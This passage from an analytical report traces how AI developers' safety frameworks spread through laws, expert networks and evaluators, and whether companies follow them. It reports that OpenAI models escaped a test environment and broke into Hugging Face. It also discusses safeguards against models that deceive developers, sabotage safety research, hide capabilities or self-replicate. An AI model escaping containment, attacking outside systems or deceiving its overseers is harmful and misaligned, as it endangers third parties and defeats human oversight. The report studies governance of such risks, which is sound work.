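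This history makes it harder to separate mimetic from coercive isomorphism. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in 2027 might publish its first framework, with capability thresholds, because California requires one. That decision would be coercive. But California copied the threshold requirement from what leading companies already had, so the developer would come to resemble Anthropic even if it has never read Anthropic's policy.

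Researchers can still separate the two by looking for features that entered through the law. A 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is much more informative than capability thresholds, which don't help because they appear in both the statutes and the earlier company policies. If that deadline starts to appear in company frameworks after SB 53, the state is the likely source. If a company the law doesn't cover also adopts the deadline, it is probably imitating companies that were required to.

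### Do legal duties produce different texts?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and the company addresses the new laws through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If the law had simply made the existing policy compulsory, Anthropic might not have needed the second document.

A company's voluntary policy and its legal documents can diverge because different people control their content. Anthropic was free to drop cyber operations from its voluntary policy in February 2026. But California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out with little human control, so Anthropic has to address them in its legal documents as long as that definition stands. Keeping the two separate probably also lets a company state ambitious goals in its voluntary policy with less risk that the attorney general will treat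 them as enforceable promises. Anthropic rewrote its policy eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but that timing alone is weak evidence of a legal motive, and the company gives other reasons for the change.

OpenAI's documents show the difference more concretely. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main risks. The second version, from 2025, dropped persuasion and tracked only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The legal document OpenAI published in 2026 covers harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Harmful manipulation is closely related to persuasion, and OpenAI included it once the EU expected companies to address it.

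OpenAI's legal text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers more kinds of danger than its voluntary framework, but the voluntary one applies to some models earlier. The *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definition of a covered model from California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in wording close to SB 53's, in some cases to internal models that might get around human oversight. The voluntary framework's Critical thresholds apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

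These differences are good evidence of coercion, because the added risks and borrowed definitions match the laws and differ from what OpenAI had chosen for itself. They also suggest that the voluntary frameworks were not written mainly to satisfy a regulator. If they had been, OpenAI would have had less reason to keep both.

The timing is harder to interpret for Google DeepMind, which added harmful manipulation to its voluntary framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published its Code. The company had already told the UK government in October 2023 that tests for persuasion and manipulation were a priority. The Code may have affected when Google DeepMind added the risk, or it may have had no effect.

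### The laws in late 2026

California's law and the European duties are in force. According to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must register with the state from November 2026. Michigan and Massachusetts are considering bills with a similar structure.

The federal government, by contrast, has mostly opposed state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome ones. Its position softened somewhat after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on a large scale. But the order that followed in June only set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to models before release.

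On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. CSIS found that the draft's section on the most capable models relies on the same core duties as the state laws. If Congress passes it in that form, developers would still have to publish safety frameworks, and the requirement would have spread from one company's policy to national law in about three years. If Congress instead overrides the state laws without replacing their requirements, California and New York could no longer make developers publish frameworks, and researchers could see which American companies keep theirs anyway. Europe's rules would still apply to companies that sell their models there, so it would be hard to tell whether those companies were acting voluntarily.

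## What staff, advisers and professional bodies carried between companies

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) had proposed most of that framework's parts four months earlier. It argued that developers should test their models for abilities that could kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, the first three companies to publish frameworks. Another was Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, became METR in December 2023.

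### The idea before the first framework

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous abilities, among them cyberattacks, persuasion, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems. Under their proposal, a developer would test earlier or smaller models to forecast what a planned model could do, then test the new model at intervals during training. If the results were worrying, the developer would have reason to delay or pause training, or to train a weaker model instead. Further tests would help it decide whether to release the model and with what protections, and outside researchers and auditors would run their own tests. The paper ended by advising developers to "craft internal policies" for these tests and decisions.

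This is most of a safety framework, but it lacks the advance commitment. There was only a general rule for deciding when a model was dangerous, and no company had to specify which test result would trigger which safeguard. ARC Evals (now METR) asked companies to specify this in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a post published a week after Anthropic's policy.

| Part of the plan | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | ARC Evals, September 2023 |
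|---|---|---|
| When a model is too dangerous | When its abilities would be enough for extreme harm if someone misused it or it acted on harmful aims | When it shows specific abilities that the company has named in advance |
| Safeguards | Strong security and controls on release for risky models | The particular protections that each dangerous ability requires |
| Response to bad results | Delay, pause, retrain or restrict release | Pause until the protections are good enough |
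| Outside checks | Audits, research access and reports to outsiders | Ways for outsiders to verify and criticize what the company does |
| Rivals | A warning that sharing test results could make competitors rush | An exception for a company whose rivals carry on regardless |

The post came out after Anthropic's policy, but the work behind it was older. ARC Evals wrote that it had been consulting "several parties" about such policies, and a survey paper from May 2023 says ARC was already developing a standard on dangerous-capability tests for leading AI companies. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an October entry on the forum LessWrong, described the idea as proposed by ARC Evals, with a version implemented by Anthropic. METR now says it prototyped the approach. It has an obvious interest in that claim, but evidence from the time supports it.

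The two documents are not independent, because Christiano co-wrote the May paper and ARC Evals credited him with much of the intellectual content of its proposal.

### Did the first three companies copy each other?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not need to copy their frameworks' main ideas from Anthropic's. Staff at both companies had already endorsed testing for dangerous abilities, pausing in response and tightening security. Persuasion, which OpenAI's first framework tracked as a main risk, was also on the May list.

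The common source also weakens one of the better pieces of evidence for copying. Anthropic's competitor clause of October 2024 and OpenAI's of April 2025 both require the company to publicly admit any loosening of safeguards, which suggested that OpenAI's staff had read Anthropic's version. But ARC Evals had proposed a similar exception in 2023. It would let a developer continue if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception, and that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe.

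Anthropic's clause probably comes from this proposal, because it includes both the acknowledgement of danger from the company's own systems and the push for regulation. OpenAI's clause is less similar to the proposal and could come from either text. But both companies promised an announcement to the general public, which ARC Evals did not ask for, so there is still some evidence of copying.

A common source explains the shared structure better than copying does, while Anthropic's example probably mattered most in showing that a company would bind itself in public. Because 13 of the May paper's 21 authors worked for the companies that became the first adopters, the process was closer to normative isomorphism than to companies finding a text and using it. These ties existed before the companies published, as we would expect if the normative explanation were right, and they predict the content.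 They don't prove that the staff persuaded the companies, since leaders who already worried about catastrophe may have hired these people for that reason.

The idea of responsible scaling was also reaching governments. By late September 2023, ARC Evals could point to discussions of it by Anthropic, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary. When Donelan asked companies about "responsible capability scaling" that month, she was putting government pressure behind an idea that evaluators and company staff had been developing for some time.

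### How widely experts shared the norms

The survey paper that mentioned ARC's work is the best evidence that a shared standard existed before the frameworks. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The survey closed on May 8, 2023, more than four months before Anthropic published its framework.

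The researchers, all from GovAI, chose sectors, then organizations within them, then experts within each organization, and then added some people from outside those organizations. They judged expertise mainly by publications and job roles. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 replied, about half of them from AI companies. Respondents rated their agreement with 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

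On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Tests for dangerous abilities, risk assessment before release and outside audits of models each had 98% agreement. Pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous abilities had an average agreement score of 1.6. Company staff gave it 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, but with so few respondents that difference could be chance. Across all 50 practices, company staff were more favorable than academics or people in nonprofits.

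The experts gave their lowest ratings to practices that involved rivals. Notifying other companies before a release averaged 0.4, and letting their researchers examine a model beforehand averaged 0.7. The safety frameworks also largely leave rivals out, since each is one company's promise about its own models.

Schuett and colleagues thought their survey's abstract wording had probably raised agreement. A respondent could favor pausing for "sufficiently dangerous" abilities without having a specific level in mind. The later frameworks fit this pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed on having thresholds but disagreed about where to set one for cyberattacks, or whether to have one at all.

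The larger problem is the survey's sample. The researchers acknowledged that their selection probably favored experts they knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, seven had co-written the May paper on extreme risks, and its authors had thanked another five for comments or discussion. Two of the survey's seven authors had also co-written that paper. Eleven of the 33 worked at Google DeepMind, and none listed Meta, Microsoft or Amazon as an employer, although the other 18 respondents stayed anonymous. The survey is good evidence that a well-connected group agreed on standards before any company had a framework. It can't show that AI developers in general shared those standards, which matters for the companies with weak ties to the group.

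### People who changed jobs

ARC Evals expected its idea to spread through people as well as documents. It hoped companies' experience with the policies would help future regulators by giving them existing practices to start from "and people to hire".

Several of the people involved moved between organizations. Christiano worked at OpenAI before founding ARC, and in April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Jade Leung, one of two OpenAI staff who co-wrote the May paper, had helped organize a workshop on dangerous-capability tests in February 2023 and later became chief technology officer of the British institute. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, answered the GovAI survey, helped frame ARC Evals' post, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

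These moves came too late to explain the first framework, though they may help explain why governments and companies kept using the same concepts. They also fit two of DiMaggio and Powell's mechanisms. A recruit may bring a practice along because the last company used it, which is imitation, or because people across the profession consider it proper, which reflects professional norms. An outside observer cannot tell the two apart, and a change of employer shows only that an idea could have traveled. Better evidence would be a distinctive term or test that first appeared in a company's documents soon after the person arrived.

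METR connects more of these organizations than any individual could. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It also has a paid contract to advise the European AI Office, and the UK's AI Security Institute is both a partner and a funder. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses the free model access they provide. METR, which proposed the frameworks, therefore also helps test models at companies that adopted them and advises one of the regulators that now require them. METR doesn't date its work with Meta and Amazon, so that work doesn't prove that either company had ties to METR before publishing its framework in February 2025.

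### Magic and METR's example drafts

Magic, a coding start-up, published its safety policy in the summer of 2024, before most larger companies and without having publicly accepted the Seoul deadline. The policy names four dangers in passages that METR quotes: cyberattacks, automated AI research, "autonomous replication and adaptation", and "potentially" biological weapons.

The third, "autonomous replication and adaptation", is the most informative, because by then the same ability had several names. It refers to a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with obstacles without human help. The companies' White House commitments of July 2023 covered self-replication, and Shevlane and colleagues wrote of "self-proliferation". "Autonomous replication and adaptation" was ARC Evals' term. METR's comparison lists the danger under that name for only one of the twelve companies,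 Magic, so Magic's writers had very probably read ARC Evals' work, or work by someone who had.

They could have done so without speaking to anyone there, since the term was public. An acknowledgement by name would be better evidence of contact, but it can also mislead. The May paper thanks Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, for comments or discussion, but Microsoft did not publish a framework until 21 months later.

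Although Magic's policy uses METR's vocabulary, other features reflect the company's own business. A company that sells coding models has more reason to worry about cyberattacks and automated AI research than about pathogens, and the policy lists biological weapons last, with a qualifier. Magic also promised to develop its detailed tests later, before releasing a coding model at the frontier. In 2023, ARC Evals had offered guidance on much simpler policies for developers not pushing the frontier, and Magic's looks like one of these.

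METR later wrote a template for developers in this position, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, with blanks for the company to fill in. The company first runs cheap, standard tests of general ability and of skills such as biological laboratory work. While its models score below the levels it has chosen, it has to do little more. Once a model reaches one of those levels, the company must test thoroughly, tighten security, and halt development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate. It must repeat the thorough tests at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective computing power of the last one tested.

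Magic also relied heavily on test scores, but it could not have used METR's template, which cites work from December 2024, months after Magic published. If either borrowed from the other, METR borrowed from Magic. The template came too late for the first five companies to use and only just in time for those that published in February 2025.

There is little sign that those companies filled in the template. Its most distinctive term, "pre-hazard thresholds", appears in none of the passages on thresholds that METR quotes from nine frameworks. G42 does refer to "potentially hazardous AI capabilities", which resembles the template's "hazardous capability thresholds", but "hazardous" is too common a word to be strong evidence of borrowing. METR labels its drafts as illustrations, not recommendations, and offers to talk to any frontier developer that is considering a framework. Advice given in such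 conversations may have influenced the frameworks more than the drafts did, and it would leave few traces in their wording.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the standards bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is what DiMaggio and Powell call a trade association, a body through which managers learn what their peers regard as normal. All six members have published frameworks, as the normative explanation predicts.

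The dates are weaker evidence that Forum membership led companies to publish. Microsoft published 19 months after joining. Amazon and Meta took nine months, but they joined the month they signed the Seoul commitments, so the effects of membership and the pledge can't be separated. All three published in the month of the Seoul deadline. The Forum could still have influenced what they wrote. Its November 2024 brief on the components of safety frameworks gave members another common source. Its technical reports on putting the frameworks into practice began in 2025, so they could have affected only revisions.

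Standards bodies seem to have carried much less. Schuett and colleagues described a simple sequence in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down and legislators turn the standards into law, though they expected the steps to overlap. Standards for managing AI risks already existed in 2023, including a framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. Some groups were adapting them for companies that develop general-purpose AI. Legislators drew on what companies were already doing rather than wait for the adapted standards.

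The frameworks' omissions also suggest that standards bodies were not the main carriers, since their influence would probably have made the frameworks stronger on audit and weaker on model testing. Established risk management gives a prominent place to internal auditors and senior risk officers, but SaferAI found that most companies' frameworks lacked both. The experts in the 2023 survey approved of internal audit and a chief risk officer, with average scores of 1.3 and 1.4, but gave tests for dangerous abilities a much higher 1.9. A quarter of those asked about enterprise risk management, the standard corporate approach to risk across a whole organization, answered "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents had never come across it.

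### A profession, a movement or a network of experts

DiMaggio and Powell described how professions carry practices between organisations. By professions they meant occupations whose members struggle to control how they work and who may join them. The AI safety community of 2023 had the networks of a profession, but it had no required degrees or licences to control who joined.

In some respects the community looked more like a social movement. Its members wanted to change what companies did, and donors paid for much of the work. METR's stated mission is to produce evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and its supporters include foundations and pooled charitable funds. As ARC Evals, it also tried to build a coalition. It designed responsible scaling policies to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry,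 since both could agree to stop if tests found a serious danger.

The arguments that followed were about strategy, including whether responsible scaling policies helped the cause of AI safety. Members of a profession also argue, but seldom about whether their main product helps their cause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policies on LessWrong in "RSPs are pauses done right". Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, replied with "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". ARC Evals edited its own post a month after publishing it because readers feared that it would make voluntary policies look like a good substitute for regulation. It also noted that its staff held differing views on regulation and pauses.

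Political scientists have a third term, the epistemic community. The scholar Peter Haas used it for a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want adopted. The term describes the people who wrote the May paper and those who answered the survey rather well. Many of them worked inside the companies, which members of a protest movement seldom do, and their influence depended on technical knowledge that governments lacked.

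The case for calling AI safety a profession has grown stronger since then. Evaluators now have recognizable methods, employers in industry and government, and, at METR, a published policy on conflicts of interest. Illinois's SB 315 strengthens the case more than any of these because it makes outside evaluation compulsory, and accountants gained much of their standing from similar laws. But evaluators still have no agreed qualification and no body that can exclude the incompetent, so AI safety is at most becoming a profession.

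The term "expert network" best describes the period in which the first frameworks appeared, and this affects what adopting a framework implies. A hospital hires doctors who have already absorbed their profession's standards and who answer to it as well as to their employer. A developer can adopt a safety framework without employing anyone who shares the network's beliefs, because the policy was designed for skeptics too. Meta or Amazon could agree to conditional safeguards while privately expecting the conditions never to arise. Similar documents are therefore weaker evidence of shared norms in AI than they would be in medicine or law.

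### What sympathetic staff can achieve inside a company

An employee who shares the network's standards may still be unable to get a company to follow them. The closest evidence is about staff who work on AI ethics, mainly fairness, transparency and accountability. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and on attendance at industry talks and training.

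Hardly anyone at these companies opposed the ethics workers in principle, and colleagues often said they wanted to help. But the ethics workers had no authority to change a product or delay its launch, and product managers controlled the time and money. Teams often consulted them after a model was already trained, when correcting it would mean missing a deadline. Some ethics workers learned to avoid the word "ethics" and to present their proposals as ways to improve the product.

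The companies also rewarded what they could measure. One intern's job was to find evidence that a platform would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing down to prevent it, but he never saw any. Frequent reorganizations broke up the personal relationships the work depended on, and that intern had three bosses in three months. People who objected loudly felt they were risking their careers, and those from marginalized backgrounds often felt this most.

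Ali and colleagues interpreted this as decoupling, which may explain why a company can employ well-connected people for years without adopting what they recommend. Whether staff influence a company depends on whether someone senior wants their advice. In February 2025, a government deadline may have created that demand by giving employees who already favored a framework an argument their managers could not easily put off. If so, coercive and normative pressure worked together, and neither is a full explanation by itself.

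Safety staff may also be better placed than the ethics workers in this study. Engineers who received a fairness tool would ask what score they had to reach, "Is it 80%? 85%?", and the ethics workers often had no answer. A capability threshold with named safeguards is an attempt to answer that question in advance. Several interviewees wanted a formal review early in development, which a good framework also provides. But delaying a major model for a safety test costs far more than most fairness reviews, so the pressure to launch could be stronger.

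The sample is small and probably unusual. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who talked may have been more frustrated, or more secure, than those who refused. But the researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their own company. Six replied, and only one had.

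## What conduct shows about whether the frameworks are followed

A company can employ people who believe in safety frameworks, publish one, and still ignore it. With such decoupling, the company would test, train and release models roughly as it did before. If its leaders believe the danger is real, or a regulator can check on them, they should occasionally follow the framework even when doing so is costly, such as by delaying a release or paying for protections that no customer asked for.

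Outsiders can seldom tell whether companies follow their frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, few outside assessments of compliance exist, partly because most frameworks are recent, companies disclose little and there is no standard audit. The framework texts are a poor substitute for such assessments. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the texts, warned that their scores could be too low for a company that has strong internal practices but writes little down, and too high for one that makes detailed promises for the sake of its reputation and doesn't keep them.

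The remaining evidence is a systematic study of an earlier set of promises and a few cases in which a framework should have affected a decision.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what sixteen companies had done to fulfil the commitments they made to the US government starting in July 2023. The commitments did not require safety frameworks but covered some of the same topics.

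The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators covering secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team discussed and settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments.

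The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging either 17% or 23%. The researchers give both figures because they score Palantir, a data analysis company, at zero in one place and 100% in another. The averages were also low for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses (34%) and for red-teaming, or attacking one's own model to find dangerous behavior (35%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of danger the commitments named.

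The highest average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated images and audio, but half the companies made no such models and mostly got the points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. So companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or helped sales, as we would expect if they had signed mainly for appearances.

However, the scores measure what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company has good reason not to describe its defenses to potential thieves, so some of those that scored zero on model weights may have had excellent security. The study also has no measurements from before the commitments, so OpenAI's 83% could reflect things it would have done without the White House's request.

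### Did later signatories do worse?

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

The later signatories did worse, just as later adopters of executive pay plans were more likely to want approval than results. But the older studies followed practices that spread over years or decades. Only about two months separate the first two groups of signatories, which is hardly enough time for a useful practice to become an empty convention. The government probably also approached the leading developers first, in which case the signing dates are weak evidence of which companies were most eager.

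Wang and colleagues doubted that extra time explained the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They suggested instead that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. That seems plausible, because guarding model weights matters less to a company that mostly uses other companies' models, and a developer far behind the leaders has less reason to test for help with biological weapons. Apple had only about five months, so its score is weak evidence about late signing.

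Company size alone explains little about the scores, since Apple came last and Anthropic, a much smaller company, scored 80%. Disclosure habits could explain more, because a company that regularly publishes research and documentation would earn more points than a secretive one even if they behaved identically.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, predicts the scores better than the signing date. The Forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Inflection, a start-up, was the only July 2023 signatory outside the Forum, and scored 37%, below the September average. It is the only company that can separate the two explanations, because the other July signatories were the six Forum members.

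Forum membership helped most members earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point out of 30 explains only about three percentage points of the gap. The Forum may have taught its members good practice, or the most capable developers may have been more likely to join and better prepared to keep the commitments.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the Forum members with closer ties to the AI safety community, averaged 80%, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft averaged 69%. The difference is about three indicators, much smaller than the gap between members and nonmembers. On this measure, being a leading developer in regular contact with the others seems to matter more than direct ties to the community, although the community may have influenced Amazon, Meta and Microsoft through the Forum.

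### Vague, broken and rewritten commitments

Critics often describe any disappointment with a safety framework as a broken promise, including cases where the commitment was vague or the company rewrote it. Suppose a company's framework requires two weeks of outside testing before every major release. If the company skips the tests for an upgrade and argues that the upgrade isn't "major", the commitment was vague. If it skips them for a model that it calls major, it has broken the commitment. If it cuts the period to two days shortly before a release, it has rewritten the commitment before it applied to that release.

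Vague commitments are hard to use as evidence of decoupling, because no conduct clearly violates them. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to state their goals loosely to avoid inspection, but a company may also be vague because nobody knows how to measure the danger. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) found that 75 safety documents from three AI companies were loose in a related way, spreading responsibility widely and leaving accountability unclear.

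Breaking a commitment is a plain case of decoupling, but rewriting one is more ambiguous than critics tend to assume. A company that regarded its framework as decoration could ignore the text without changing it. If it changes a rule, it presumably expects someone to hold it to the text, perhaps its own staff, a journalist or a court. Rewriting is therefore evidence that the document has some force, though it may be bad for safety because it can leave the public with less protection than the company promised.

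To tell these apart, a researcher needs the version in force on the day of the decision, and the version before it.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and until May 2025 all its models used ASL-2. That month it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which is meant to stop sophisticated attackers other than governments. Anthropic called this a precaution, because it had not determined that the model needed ASL-3. But its policy required the higher level whenever the company couldn't yet show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so the decision looks more like following the policy than going beyond it.

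The new safeguards involved real work. Separate AI systems checked users' questions and the model's answers in real time, and blocked a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways round these filters. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are very large, the limit gives staff more time to notice and stop a theft.

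Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the ASL-3 protections while its best model still didn't need them. Anthropic also distinguished between two models it announced together, releasing Claude Sonnet 4, but not Opus 4, under ASL-2. Both facts are consistent with Anthropic using its framework to make decisions.

The filters required additional computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic later wrote that its policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, and that it had introduced them at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own assessment, and leaders who worried about biological weapons might have built the filters without the policy. Still, this much engineering would be surprising if the policy were purely ceremonial.

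Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also made ASL-3 easier to meet by amending a footnote on which attackers the security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a government. The new text also excluded other sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic called "a minor revision". How minor it was depends on how many employees fall into that group. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that Anthropic would otherwise have missed its own standard, but nobody has shown this, and outsiders can't tell whether the controls it had ready would have satisfied the earlier text.

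Anthropic had also changed an older promise. In 2023 it committed to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) pointed out that the company had not fully done so when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But Lovely noted that the original promise also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were missing.

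The October 2024 revision had also replaced fairly precise ASL-3 measures for released models with vaguer ones, seven months before they first applied. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post, called this acceptable because the right safeguards are hard to work out in advance. But the change made the procedure for approving a release much more important, and the post described that procedure as little more than a decision by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

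Anthropic then found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a convincing case that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

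Ambiguity of this kind lets commercial pressure influence a company's judgments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes this remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and also reports Karnofsky's view that the pressure had not led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. The decision on Opus 4 supports that view, since the company accepted the stricter level when it could have claimed that the evidence was inconclusive.

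But that test required only safeguards that Anthropic could feasibly implement. The higher levels might have required protection against the most capable governments, which the research organization RAND considers currently impossible for a company alone. Anthropic restructured its policy in version 3.0 before reaching those levels, and said so openly. Its conduct shows that a framework can change practice when the safeguards are feasible. It will remain unknown whether the old policy would have made Anthropic stop altogether, because the company withdrew that commitment before it was tested.

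### OpenAI's High and Critical models

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to be in place before release if a model reaches the High threshold, and during development if it reaches Critical. By early 2026, OpenAI was treating its recent models as High for biology and releasing them with the safeguards it had built for its GPT-5 family. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but, like Anthropic, chose more protection because it was unsure. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards included automated monitoring and a trusted access program for advanced capabilities.

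A watchdog group, the Midas Project, replied that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required, which were meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said these safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

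Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, found the text unambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't be sure about autonomy, since the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, also pointed out that OpenAI announced the associated safeguards in the introduction to the model's safety report but conceded on a later page that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

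Either OpenAI broke its commitment, as its critics say, or its reading of the wording is right and the commitment was vague. In both cases, OpenAI weakened its position by explaining its narrower reading in the report that accompanied the release instead of revising the framework beforehand. California's SB 53 had been in force for only about a month, and Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

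In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which raised the question of whether they had reached the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out a novel attack from start to finish against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

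Calvin and others thought the models appeared to have crossed the threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that the company did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report after a review. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, also thought the models had reached Critical, but acknowledged that "all severity levels" left room for dispute, since the attack might not have involved the most severe kind of flaw. That objection applies only to the first route; under the second, the argument would be about whether the attack was novel and the target well defended. The case shows that the wording is vague and that outsiders lack the evidence to establish a breach.

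OpenAI acted more decisively with its next model, Astra. In August it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had introduced isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, and that it paused any work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

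When OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on September 1, it limited access to the most powerful cyber tools, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. It also warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to adopt such disruptive measures voluntarily.

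The framework was not the only possible cause, though. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI named both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for strengthening its controls. Almost any company would have tightened security after such an attack. But Astra had taken no part in it, so the framework probably helps explain why OpenAI restricted this model before releasing it.

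The promise to halt development is also limited because OpenAI decides which safeguards would meet a Critical standard, and so largely determines how long a halt lasts. The Astra case didn't test this limit.

### Late and missing safety reports

Most developers publish a safety report, usually called a model card or system card, with a new model. Outsiders rely mainly on these reports to learn whether a company ran the tests its framework calls for. In the spring of 2025, according to Lovely, Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before publishing a report on it, and the first version of the report had few details. That April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Late reports and shorter testing periods both make a framework harder to check. But a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, and quick tests may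 be adequate if staff have automated them.

A later dispute at Google was over whether an update required new tests. On February 12, 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher notes that Google's framework requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

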